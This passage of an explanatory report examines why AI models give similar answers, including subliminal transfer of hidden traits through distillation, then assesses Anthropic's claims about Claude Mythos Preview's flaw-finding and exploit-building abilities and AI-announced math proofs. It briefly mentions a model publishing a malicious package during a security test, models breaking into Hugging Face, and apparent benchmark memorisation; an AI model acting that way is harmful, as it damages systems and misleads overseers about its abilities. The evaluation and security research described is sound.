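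The researchers then added one finished metaphor for each topic to the training examples. The metaphor rose to between 48 and 92% of answers when it was already the model's favourite, but reached only 1 to 12% when it was the model's sixth choice. A single example comparing time to a sandwich had no effect, and the model kept comparing time to a river.

Fortier and colleagues go too far in concluding that fine-tuning can reveal and amplify a shared answer but not introduce one. In their own follow-up, the model learned an implausible comparison from five to seven copies of the same example, and a company's fine-tuning data could easily repeat something that often.

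They also found favourite metaphors in models that had not been fine-tuned. When simply asked to continue a sentence about time, the pretrained Llama gave varied metaphors, from a rubber band to a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, as a chatbot might, 87% of the metaphors were about rivers. Pretrained models from three developers all favoured a shadow for doubt and a bridge for language, but Olmo 3 and Qwen3 favoured a thief for time. Since finished models mostly compare time to a river, later training may sometimes determine which of several clichés a model favours.

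Parikh's results support the same conclusion. He took about six of the most popular answers in each category and checked which one a pretrained model gave the highest probability. That answer was also the most popular among finished models in 56 to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Fine-tuning did not raise that share, although it made the top answer more dominant in the largest model.

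Models don't simply pick the most common word. "Potato" is more frequent in English than "carrot", yet models gave it only 4 times in 828 answers when naming a vegetable. If they had chosen from the same list of answers in proportion to word frequency, the top answer would have averaged 12% of responses instead of 63%. Pretraining must teach something more specific, perhaps which examples people give when they need a typical vegetable, but nobody has traced these preferences to particular documents.

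Models trained on identical text still don't agree on everything. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared models that differed only in the random choices made during training. Their predictions first became more alike, as the models learned how common each word is, then diverged as they learned to use context. The larger models' predictions slowly became more alike again. The smallest models' predictions ended about as different as they had begun, and predictions of rare words could end up more different than at the start. All these models were tiny, with at most 410 million parameters, but the results suggest that training on the same text makes models agree mainly where the text strongly favours one continuation.

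In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the more ambitious "platonic representation hypothesis" that networks converge on the same internal representation of the world as they grow, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. They acknowledged that the similarity they measured between vision and language models was low, at about 0.16 out of a maximum of 1. Gröger and colleagues argued in 2026 that common measures of similarity rise with network size even when the networks do not really agree. After they corrected for this, most of the overall convergence disappeared, though networks still tended to agree on which items are close neighbours.

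Even if the hypothesis were true, it would explain little about why models give the same answers. Two models could represent oaks, elms and birches in exactly the same way and still choose different trees when asked to name one.

Shared text best explains which answers models converge on, but not why finished models give those answers so much more often than pretrained models do.

### Raters who prefer the familiar

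Rewards could explain that extra concentration if people slightly prefer familiar text, because equally good answers would then earn different rewards. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. According to the summary of their evidence in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), raters tend to favour answers to which pretrained models assign higher probability, even when the answers are equally correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) stresses that the fault is in the data, not only in the algorithm. A company that measured its raters' preferences perfectly would therefore still reward the bias.

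To see the effect, suppose that the reward is an answer's true quality plus a bonus for familiarity:

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y|x)

Here q is the quality, π_ref(y|x) is the starting model's probability for the answer, and α is the strength of the bias. The optimum for RL with a penalty multiplies the starting probability by exp(r/β). The bonus contributes exp((α/β) · log π_ref), which is just π_ref raised to the power α/β. The result is

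π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(q(x, y)/β)

If all the answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for each and cancels out. Training then raises the starting probabilities to a power above 1 and rescales them to add up to 1, which shifts probability from unlikely answers to likely ones.

Suppose a model has three equally good metaphors for time, with starting probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and that β is 0.1.

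| Strength of bias | Power | River | Thief | Weaver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| α = 0.1 | 2 | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| α = 0.3 | 4 | 86.6% | 11.2% | 2.2% |
| α = 0.5 | 6 | 95.2% | 4.4% | 0.4% |

Two models that start with these probabilities would produce the same metaphor 38% of the time, rising to 76% after training with α = 0.3. But if the second model had started with the thief at 50% and the river at 30%, the same training would reduce agreement from 34% to about 19%, because each model would produce its initially most likely metaphor even more often. In this version of the argument, rewards amplify agreement that pretraining has already produced.

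However, the answers raters find most familiar may not be the most probable ones under each company's own model. Suppose that raters everywhere find the river most familiar, so that the bonus at both companies depends on the first model's probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. With α = 0.3, the model that originally gave the thief most often would then give the river 71% of the time. Raters' shared taste could therefore make models give the same answers even where pretraining had left them different.

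The timing of the change counts against typicality bias as the main cause. Parikh tested saved copies of open models from successive stages of training. The table gives the share of these copies' answers that matched the most common answer among the 105 models.

| Stage | Olmo 3.1 32B | Olmo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 23% | 25% | 5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54% | 37% | 22% |
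| Preference training | 58% | 43% | 19% |
| RL | 57% | 42% | 18% |

Most of the increase comes during supervised fine-tuning, before preference training. Some of it occurs only because pretrained models don't reliably answer questions. Preference training, where typicality bias would enter, adds 4 to 6 points in the Olmo models and subtracts 3 points in Tülu.

Preferences seem to matter more for longer answers. Qiu and colleagues found that the embedding distance between Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 was 0.252 after fine-tuning. It fell by about a third, to 0.172, after preference training, the stage where the theory predicts a drop, and then to 0.164 after RL. But the Allen Institute made both models, and similar training data could also have brought them together.

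Other researchers disagree about which stage of training makes a single model's answers less varied. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu, who attributes the loss to preference training and finds that fine-tuning preserves diversity. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites another study, in which the stage depends on the model. These studies measure how much one model repeats itself, so they don't directly show when different companies' models start to agree.

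Typicality bias could also act earlier than the table suggests, because the models that write most fine-tuning examples have usually been through preference training. A new model would pick up the raters' preferences by imitating those examples. On current evidence, preference rewards probably explain a small part of the agreement on one-word answers and a larger part of the similarity between long ones. Their indirect effect, through examples written by other models, could be bigger than either of these direct effects.

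### Copying between companies

Several companies have accused rivals of distilling their models. In January 2025, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek, but did not publish the evidence. In a later paper on R1 in Nature, DeepSeek denied deliberately including OpenAI's outputs in pretraining, but acknowledged that web pages it had collected contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models.

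Anthropic made a more detailed accusation in February 2026, alleging that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 13 million of these to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, details of the requests and other technical traces, with some confirmation from partners. The three companies did not immediately respond to reporters.

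Outsiders can't check the traces, and Anthropic had reasons to publicise the case. The three companies are its competitors, and it used the case to argue for limits on exports of advanced chips. Still, inventing a specific number of accounts would be riskier than voicing a general suspicion. Even if every detail is right, the logs would show only that the companies collected Claude's answers, not how much those answers changed the finished models.

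Copying by Chinese companies also can't explain why American models agree with one another. Parikh scored each model by how surprising its answers were given the other models' answers, and the American and Chinese groups were about equally conventional, at 1.54 and 1.59 bits. (One extra bit means a model's answers are, on average, half as likely among the other models.) Indirect copying is a more plausible general cause, because every company that collects recent web pages also collects text written by its rivals' models.

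The word "serendipity" is an example of how a model-written answer might enter a model through its training data. Parikh prompted the pretrained Olmo 3.1 to pick a word about 200 times, and "serendipity" never appeared. After fine-tuning, it was the most common answer, at 14%. The fine-tuning data included a simulated tool for generating random words, which returned "serendipity" more often than any other word. In this model, preference training then reduced the share to 7%, and RL reduced it to 2%. Parikh treats the link to the data as a correlation because he did not remove the examples and retrain. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites a similar case, in which Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's stock story about a character called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its later training data.

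Distillation doesn't always make a model conventional. DeepSeek trained a March 2025 version of its V3 model partly on the outputs of its own R1, and that version gave eight identical answers in 35 of 96 categories. V3.2 descends from that version and also has AI-written reasoning in its training history, but it gave eight identical answers in only seven categories and was the third most unusual of the 105 models. DeepSeek did not repeat pretraining between the two versions, so the difference must come from its later training choices.

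If companies copied one another's answers wholesale, their models should share mannerisms as well as ideas. Qiu and colleagues in effect tested this by scoring the similarity of answers from 18 models. A score of 1 means that different models' answers are as alike as repeated answers from one model, and 0 means that they are no more alike than random answers. The overall meaning of answers scored 0.905, but opening lines scored 0.115 and closing lines 0.101. This evidence is limited because a company could remove openings and closings before training, and most of the models were small and open-weight. Still, the pattern fits common ideas from shared text better than wholesale copying.

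### Hidden traits and their limits

Copying might also pass on habits that nobody can see in the copied text. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and removed any list that didn't fit a strict format. They then trained a second copy of the original model on the remaining lists. That copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training.

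The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different origins. The researchers give a mathematical reason. If two models start with the same parameters, a small training step that makes the student imitate the teacher's outputs also moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about. The student can therefore pick up traits unrelated to those outputs. If the models start with different parameters, the same step isn't guaranteed to have that effect.

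OpenAI, Anthropic and Google pretrain their models separately, so hidden traits are unlikely to pass between them this way. Such traits can still pass when a company builds on another's published model, as the Allen Institute did when it made Tülu 3 from Llama 3.1. Habits visible in the text, such as naming oaks or flattering users, can pass to any model that imitates the text.

Distillation therefore explains specific oddities and similarities between particular models well, but it explains agreement across the whole industry less well. Pretraining text probably does more to determine which answer models favour, as it may also have done for blackmail. Fine-tuning then makes that answer dominant, and an unknown part of that effect comes from indirect copying.

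Parikh's data offer one way to look for copying between companies. He tested all 5,460 pairs of models for rare answers that they shared more often than their general habits would predict, and no pair stood out. But 96 questions are too few to show much about any single pair. When he grouped models by family, models in the same family did share particular rare answers. With more questions, an outsider could run the same test on Claude and the models of the three companies that Anthropic accused, without anyone's logs.

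Separating the other causes requires new training runs. Parikh proposes fine-tuning an open model with and without the AI-written examples that contain "serendipity". A larger experiment could replace all the AI-written examples with human ones while keeping the same pretrained model and rewards. If the finished model still named oaks 95% of the time, copied outputs could not be the main reason.

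## Claude Mythos Preview and the claim that it was too dangerous to release

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but very few people could test it. The company reported that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, and decided not to release it to the public. Instead, it gave access through Project Glasswing to selected organisations that maintain important software, so that they could start repairing their systems.

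In their technical account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Mythos could find zero-days (previously unknown flaws) in every major operating system and web browser, and could build exploits (working attacks that use a flaw). They described only a few examples because more than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed.

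The announcement makes three claims: that Mythos finds serious flaws, that it far exceeds earlier models, and that it was too dangerous to release. Each needs its own evidence, because a model could find thousands of flaws without being much better than its predecessor, or be much better without being too dangerous to release.

### What the critics wanted to know

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, pointed out that Anthropic had published no false-positive rate and no comparison with existing automated security tools. She added that withholding the model suited Anthropic's "safety first" image while making it harder for experts to check the claims. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that the claim of "thousands" of severe flaws rested on just 198 manual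 checks.

*Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, compares the announcement to a highlight reel because Anthropic had shown its successes, but outsiders couldn't see how often Mythos had wrongly flagged sound code as vulnerable.

Newport, who had also doubted that OpenAI's models went rogue, questioned whether any of this was new. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, he notes that Anthropic had already said its earlier model, Opus 4.6, found more than 500 zero-day vulnerabilities. Mythos scored 83.1% on a security benchmark where Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, which he considers solid progress rather than a nightmarish leap. He also cites reports that small, cheap models could find the same flaws.

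Khlaaf was only partly right about access. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company had given the model to several outside groups for testing, including government organisations, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its results that same month. But most independent researchers could not try the model.

### Whether the flaws are real

Carlini and colleagues put each program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked Mythos to find a vulnerability. Mythos read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and wrote a report with a demonstration. Many copies worked at once, each starting from a different file, and the files that Claude had rated most likely to contain flaws came first. Another copy then discarded trivial reports. Human contractors checked the most serious reports before Anthropic sent them to the maintainers.

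The oldest flaw had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When two computers exchange data, the receiver tells the sender which pieces have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. It did not check whether the start of an acknowledged range was valid. An attacker could choose a starting number so far out of range that the computer's arithmetic overflowed, and the number counted as both below and above the same limit. OpenBSD would then delete the only item in its list, try to attach a new item to the deleted one, and crash.

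Finding this flaw and several dozen others took about 1,000 runs and cost under $20,000. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

Most of the flaws Carlini and colleagues describe involve programs misusing memory. A standard tool can confirm these automatically when a demonstration of the flaw runs, so false alarms of this kind are easy to catch. But a real flaw is not always a serious danger. The researchers thought a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg would be hard to turn into a working attack.

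The human reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of the 198 reports. But Anthropic sent them its most serious reports rather than a random sample, and agreement about severity doesn't measure the false-positive rate. These are bigger weaknesses than the sample size, since a random sample of 198 would have a margin of error of only about 4 percentage points.

Anthropic later published fuller figures. Ottenheimer (2026), a critic who writes the security blog flyingpenguin, complained in June that Mythos had reported 23,019 vulnerabilities and shown only 75 fixes. In another post, Ottenheimer breaks the total down:

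| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws that Mythos reported | 23,019 |
| Flaws that Mythos rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Flaws that people checked | 1,752 |
| Flaws that proved real (90.6% of those checked) | about 1,590 |

Ottenheimer is right that 23,019 is the model's own unchecked count. But these figures support the original claim better than he allows. If the unchecked reports in the high or critical group were only half as likely to be real as the checked ones, that group would still contain about 3,600 real flaws, though some may be less severe than Mythos rated them.

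Anthropic had shown few fixes by June. The 75 that Ottenheimer cites equal only about 5% of the flaws that people had confirmed. A fix is good evidence that a flaw was real, but maintainers may not have got to the other reports yet, so a missing fix is weak evidence that a flaw wasn't real.

Carlini and colleagues also gave readers a way to check their honesty about flaws they could not yet describe. For each of several secret reports, they published a hash, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters a word. They promised to publish the reports themselves within 135 days of notifying the maintainers. Once the reports are published, anyone can use the hashes to confirm that Anthropic already had them in April, though the hashes don't show how many other flaws existed.

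### What the partners found

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) is the best outside summary. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, judged Mythos as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no new kinds of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks reported that models including Mythos and some of OpenAI's had done the equivalent of a year's security testing in under three weeks. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of newly recorded high and critical vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above in May.

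Spending may have contributed as much to that surge as Mythos did. Anthropic had offered partners up to $100 million in credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent as much running them. Some partners also sell security products, and a frightening new model is good for their business. *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* describes more than 500 hours of testing by one such company, Tenable, and attributes the results to the combination of the model, Tenable's own testing software and expert oversight.

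Mythos's weakest result was on curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data. It reported five flaws, of which only one was real, and that one was of low severity. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos found more problems, or more advanced ones, than earlier tools. This is close to the comparison Khlaaf had asked for, though it covers only one program. Epoch AI notes that curl's developers had already used several AI scanners, so there may have been little left to find.

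### Small models and the same flaws

The claim that small models can match Mythos comes mainly from the security start-up AISLE. Newport reports that AISLE's Stanislav Fort tested eight existing models on a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had showcased, and all eight found it. Newport also cites the chief executive of Hugging Face, who reported that small models recovered much of Mythos's analysis. A commenter on the post objected that the chief executive was describing the same experiment, so the two reports may be only one piece of evidence.

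The commenter also quoted AISLE's warning that it had given the models the flawed function (a short, self-contained piece of a program) directly, often with hints such as "consider wraparound behavior". AISLE called the results an upper bound on how the models would do in a fully autonomous search.

Pointing a model at the right function removes most of the difficulty of a search. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, and one contains a serious flaw. Two models always recognise the flaw, but one also flags 10% of sound functions and the other flags 0.1%. Across the whole program, the first would raise about 1,000 false alarms and the second about 10. Both would get a perfect score if they were shown only the flawed function. The essay on Schneier's site cites research showing that models that detected nearly every real flaw also reported plausible but nonexistent ones in repaired code.

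AISLE reasonably replies that a good search system narrows the code down before the model looks closely. Anthropic's system did some of this too, by ranking files and giving each copy of Mythos one file to start from. But searching a whole file without hints is much harder than checking a single function with them, and AISLE's test left out the narrowing step. The result shows that small models can recognise some of these flaws, but not that they could have found them.

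Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* tests something closer to a search for flaws. About 80% of the flaws Mythos reported were real, but it found only 13.9% of the flaws in the test. An open-weight model did better on both measures for $4.29 a run. An earlier Claude model was as accurate as Mythos and found 69% more flaws.

Semgrep sells a competing tool, and it used an AI judge to score Mythos but a fixed matching rule for the other models. It also ran Mythos inside an Anthropic product set up to look for many kinds of flaw. These differences could explain some of the gap, but the result is still evidence against the idea that Mythos is far ahead at finding flaws in every setting. A fair test would give several models the same unfamiliar programs and the same budget, then have people check every report without knowing which model wrote it.

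### How far Mythos exceeded earlier models

Anthropic's own results suggest that Mythos improved on Opus 4.6 more in building exploits than in finding flaws. Carlini and colleagues ran several models once on each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source programs and graded the worst crash each model caused. Mythos caused 595 crashes in the two mildest grades, compared with roughly 250 to 275 for Opus 4.6. Mythos also caused ten crashes in the most serious grade, full control of the program, while Opus 4.6 caused none.

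The gap was wider in a test on Firefox. Opus 4.6 turned known flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times. But the test version of Firefox lacked some of the browser's normal defences, and nearly all of Mythos's successes used the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, the rate of full success fell from 72% to 4.4%.

AISI's tests don't depend on Anthropic's choice of examples. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. No model could complete any of these before April 2025. AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. The attack in one range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

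In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer checkpoint of Mythos and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Model | Completed The Last Ones | Completed Cooling Tower, a second range |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

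The newer Mythos succeeded in six of ten attempts on The Last Ones and GPT-5.5 in three of ten, a gap that could easily be luck. If the two models were equally good, Mythos would lead by at least this much about 18% of the time. It would lead by at least the observed margins on both ranges only about 2% of the time, so Mythos was probably better.

### The argument over months

Critics and supporters have tried to measure the jump by how many months ahead of the existing trend Mythos was. *How good is Mythos?*, a blog post from May, combined the available hacking tests and put Mythos 0.75 months ahead and GPT-5.5 1.36 months ahead. A month later, Epoch AI put Mythos seven months ahead and GPT-5.5 two or three.

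Part of the difference arises because the May post relied on tests of the earlier checkpoint in the table, while Glasswing's partners had received the stronger one. Epoch AI agrees that the earlier checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5.

The rest comes mainly from the choice of tests. Epoch AI adapted its Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on a single scale. In its basic form, the index gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and assumes that

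expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

where a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Fitting this to a large table of results gives every model a value of C, even if no two models took all the same tests.

The formula also shows why easy tests hide differences between models. If a = 1, two models whose capabilities are one point apart score 95% and 98% on a benchmark three points below the weaker model's level, but 50% and 73% on a benchmark at that level.

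The May post's strongest evidence against a jump was the CyberGym benchmark, on which Mythos scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym is effectively saturated. Epoch AI also used newer and harder tests, including ExploitGym, the benchmark OpenAI's models were being tested on when they broke into Hugging Face.

Epoch AI's figure is the better estimate for the version that partners used, but its 90% interval runs from 3 to 13 months, and some of the scores come from Anthropic. The benchmarks mostly measure how well a model builds exploits. The index also doesn't adjust for price. According to the May post, GPT-5.5 cost four to five times less per token, so the gap could shrink or even reverse if both models had the same budget.

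The size of Mythos's lead in general ability is also disputed. Anthropic's version of the index, which plotted only the company's own models, put Mythos five to seven months ahead of their trend. The May post used Epoch AI's method to compare Mythos with models from all companies and found a lead of one to two months. The range for the lower estimate included zero.

One of the general scores, 93.9% on a set of 500 programming problems called SWE-bench Verified, also looks too high. OpenAI had found serious faults in at least 16.4% of the problems, such as tests that rejected correct solutions, so a model that hadn't seen the solutions might not score much above 84%. Mythos must have passed more than half of the faulty problems, which suggests that it had memorised some solutions from its training data. Anthropic denies that memorisation is the main reason for Mythos's improvement.

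Both index results can be right, because a company can speed up without the whole industry doing so. One argument is that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, at different times, when they adopted large-scale reinforcement learning (RL). Suppose a company's score rises 10 points a year before the change and 15 points a year afterwards. One year after the change, its models are 5 points above its old trend, which puts them six months ahead of it. If a rival had made the same change earlier, the best score in the industry could already have been rising at the faster rate.

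OpenAI released the first widely known model of this kind, o1, in late 2024. Anthropic attributes Mythos's above-trend gains to factors other than AI speeding up its own research. Those factors could include a one-time change in training, a larger model, or better data. After a one-time change, later models would stay on the steeper line, whereas continuing acceleration would push them above it. Testing this would require scores on one index for both companies' models and the dates when each company expanded its RL. The companies keep most of those details secret.

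On hacking in particular, Mythos and GPT-5.5 did beat the earlier trend. AISI had estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks models could complete reliably had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Carlini and colleagues say that they did not explicitly train Mythos to hack, and that the ability followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. If so, rival companies that reward their models for success at ordinary programming should end up with models that are similarly good at hacking, even if they don't intend to.

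### Whether it was too dangerous to release

Anthropic's safety policy did not require it to withhold Mythos, as the company states in the system card. It also judges the risk of catastrophe from the model to be low. Withholding the model was at the company's discretion, so outsiders had no published threshold to check the decision against.

Its main worry, according to Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, was Mythos's ability to turn flaws into the parts of an attack and combine them into a complete exploit. Much of the criticism, including the experiments with small models and the curl result, is about finding flaws, so it hardly addresses this worry. Carlini and colleagues reported that Anthropic engineers with no security training had asked for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. If that is typical, a public release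 would have given many people an ability they lacked.

AISI was more cautious about what Mythos could do in practice. It concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a foothold. AISI could not say whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended networks, because its tests had no active defenders and did not penalize models for setting off alarms. Reuters' *Analysis-Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026) quotes Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cybersecurity official, as saying that criminals had become very good without AI and could already carry out a ransomware attack in under an hour.

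The public could use GPT-5.5 within about a month of the Mythos announcement, and no catastrophe followed. This is evidence against the most alarming predictions. It is weaker evidence about Mythos itself, because Mythos was better at building exploits and OpenAI's public models have filters that block many attacks.

Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start, and how much that helps depends on how long it lasts. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Anyone can remove the safeguards from open-weight models. The lead may be longer in building exploits. The Decoder reports that a joint British and American evaluation found Moonshot's Kimi K3 far behind the leading American models, which averaged about 76% on a test of this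 skill.

A half-year head start helps only if people use it to repair their software. Anthropic had shown only 75 fixes by June, two months after the announcement, partly because people had to check the reports before maintainers received them. Withholding the model probably gave defenders more time, but the June count came too early to show how much of that time they used.

By late 2026, other models had overtaken Mythos Preview. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on a much harder cyber range, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168, and that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, from earlier in the year, failed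 every time.

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, there were no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI has not yet reported results for other companies' models on this range, so there is no direct comparison with Mythos.

OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability "Critical" but still released it to the public, with safeguards. In June, Anthropic had similarly offered the public a filtered version of its next model, Mythos 5 (the model that published a malicious package during a security test). Both companies evidently came to think that filters could make a powerful hacking model safe enough to sell. The judgement that Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release therefore depended on the quality of the safeguards available in April as well as on the model.

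### Why outsiders struggled to test Claude Fable 5

The filtered version of Mythos 5 was called Claude Fable 5. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains why independent testers could not measure it properly. Software screened every prompt for questions about hacking, biology, chemistry or the engineering of AI models. In Anthropic's own apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged prompts instead of Fable. Developers who connected to the model directly got a refusal unless they had chosen to send flagged prompts to Opus.

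Testers had to decide whether to count those answers, and the testing company Vals AI published scores both ways. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable came second with 93.2% when Opus's answers counted, and 94th with 55.6% when each refusal counted as a failure. Opus therefore supplied about 38 of the 93 points. The overall Vals index fell only from 75.1% to 74.9%, because few of its other questions set off the filters.

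Switching models mid-task made things worse. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computing tasks, Fable refused about 35% of the tasks. In Claude Code, the only sign that Opus had taken over was an entry in a separate log. On tasks that Fable completed by itself, it passed 22.8%, slightly below GPT-5.5's 23.8% and well above Opus's 15.8%. The filters had removed many of the science tasks, so these scores compare the models only on the remaining ones.

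Anthropic also required users to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of reasoning puzzles, refused to expose its secret questions on those terms, so it did not run its official test.

Vals AI found that the filtered model refused nearly 100% of cybersecurity questions, which is the most important result for judging the claims about hacking. The filters worked as Anthropic intended, but they also prevented outsiders from measuring the ability that had made Mythos famous. Anthropic could keep the filters for the public but give vetted testers an unfiltered version, as it had done for AISI, and let them publish whatever they found. Testers would still need to report separately what ordinary users can get the filtered model to do, and repeat that test whenever Anthropic adjusts the filters.

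### A verdict on each claim

**The claim that Mythos finds serious flaws is true.** Human checks, repaired software and the partners' reports all support it. "Thousands" of flaws is a reasonable estimate, but the exact number is uncertain, and the largest published count includes many that nobody has checked.

The claim that Mythos far exceeds earlier models is largely true of building exploits, where the version that partners received was several months ahead of the trend. The claim is unproven for finding flaws, because no public test gave Mythos and its predecessors the same programs and the same budget. Mythos did lead GPT-5.5, but by less than the announcement led many readers to expect.

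A limited release was a defensible precaution, since Mythos made attacks easier and Anthropic did not yet have the filters it later put on Fable 5. The evidence does not show that an ordinary release in April would have caused a disaster. Nobody can test that now, but companies could publish how often their filters block serious attacks and how often attackers get through. Those records would make it much easier to judge how useful the precaution was.

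## Mathematical results announced by AI companies

Outsiders can check a mathematical claim more easily than almost anything else an AI company announces. People checked only 8% of the software flaws that Mythos reported, but anyone can download a computer-checked proof and rerun the whole check. Even without such a proof, one knowledgeable person can sometimes expose a false claim in a single reply.

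In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, wrote on social media that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" (Fortune, 2025). GPT-5 had in fact found papers that already contained the solutions. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website that tracks the problems Paul Erdős posed, called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". In a reply quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025), Bloom explained that "open" on his site means only "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it".

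The claim had become stronger as people repeated it. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified 10 problems "listed as open", which was true. Weil described them as "previously unsolved". The Decoder reports that other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim, and that Weil later deleted his post.

Bloom could catch the mistake without access to the model because he knew what his own label meant and which papers GPT-5 had found. A proof checker would not have helped, since the published solutions were presumably correct and the error was about who had solved the problems.

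OpenAI was more careful in May 2026, when one of its models disproved something mathematicians had believed for nearly 80 years. *OpenAI claims it solved an 80-year-old math problem* (2026) reports that the company published supporting remarks from outside mathematicians, including Bloom. His support was good evidence because he had already contradicted the company in public.

### What a proof checker establishes

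Many of the 2026 results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which definitions, theorems and proofs are all written as code. A program checks every step and accepts the file only if the conclusion follows from the stated definitions. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's models to prove a general form of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859. The proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). To know what it proves, a reader needs to read only the final statement and the definitions behind it.

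Those few lines do need careful reading, because Lean can't check whether they describe the famous problem. In July 2025, a newcomer to a Lean forum posted *New Member*, which announced a 9,250-line proof of the Yang–Mills problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. The proof relied on a framework the poster had invented. Such a file can pass every check and still leave the problem unsolved if its definition of Yang–Mills theory isn't the one physicists use.

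A company's formal theorem can also differ from the one in its paper. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns the puzzle of setting n switches to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three switches. Trying every setting takes 2^n attempts. Under the hypothesis, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero.

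OpenAI's paper describes a method whose exponent grows like n · log log n / √(log n). Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly slower method, with (log log n)² in place of log log n. Both exponents eventually fall below any fixed fraction of n, so either method refutes the hypothesis. The difference doesn't change the result here, but the Lean check alone would not have revealed it.

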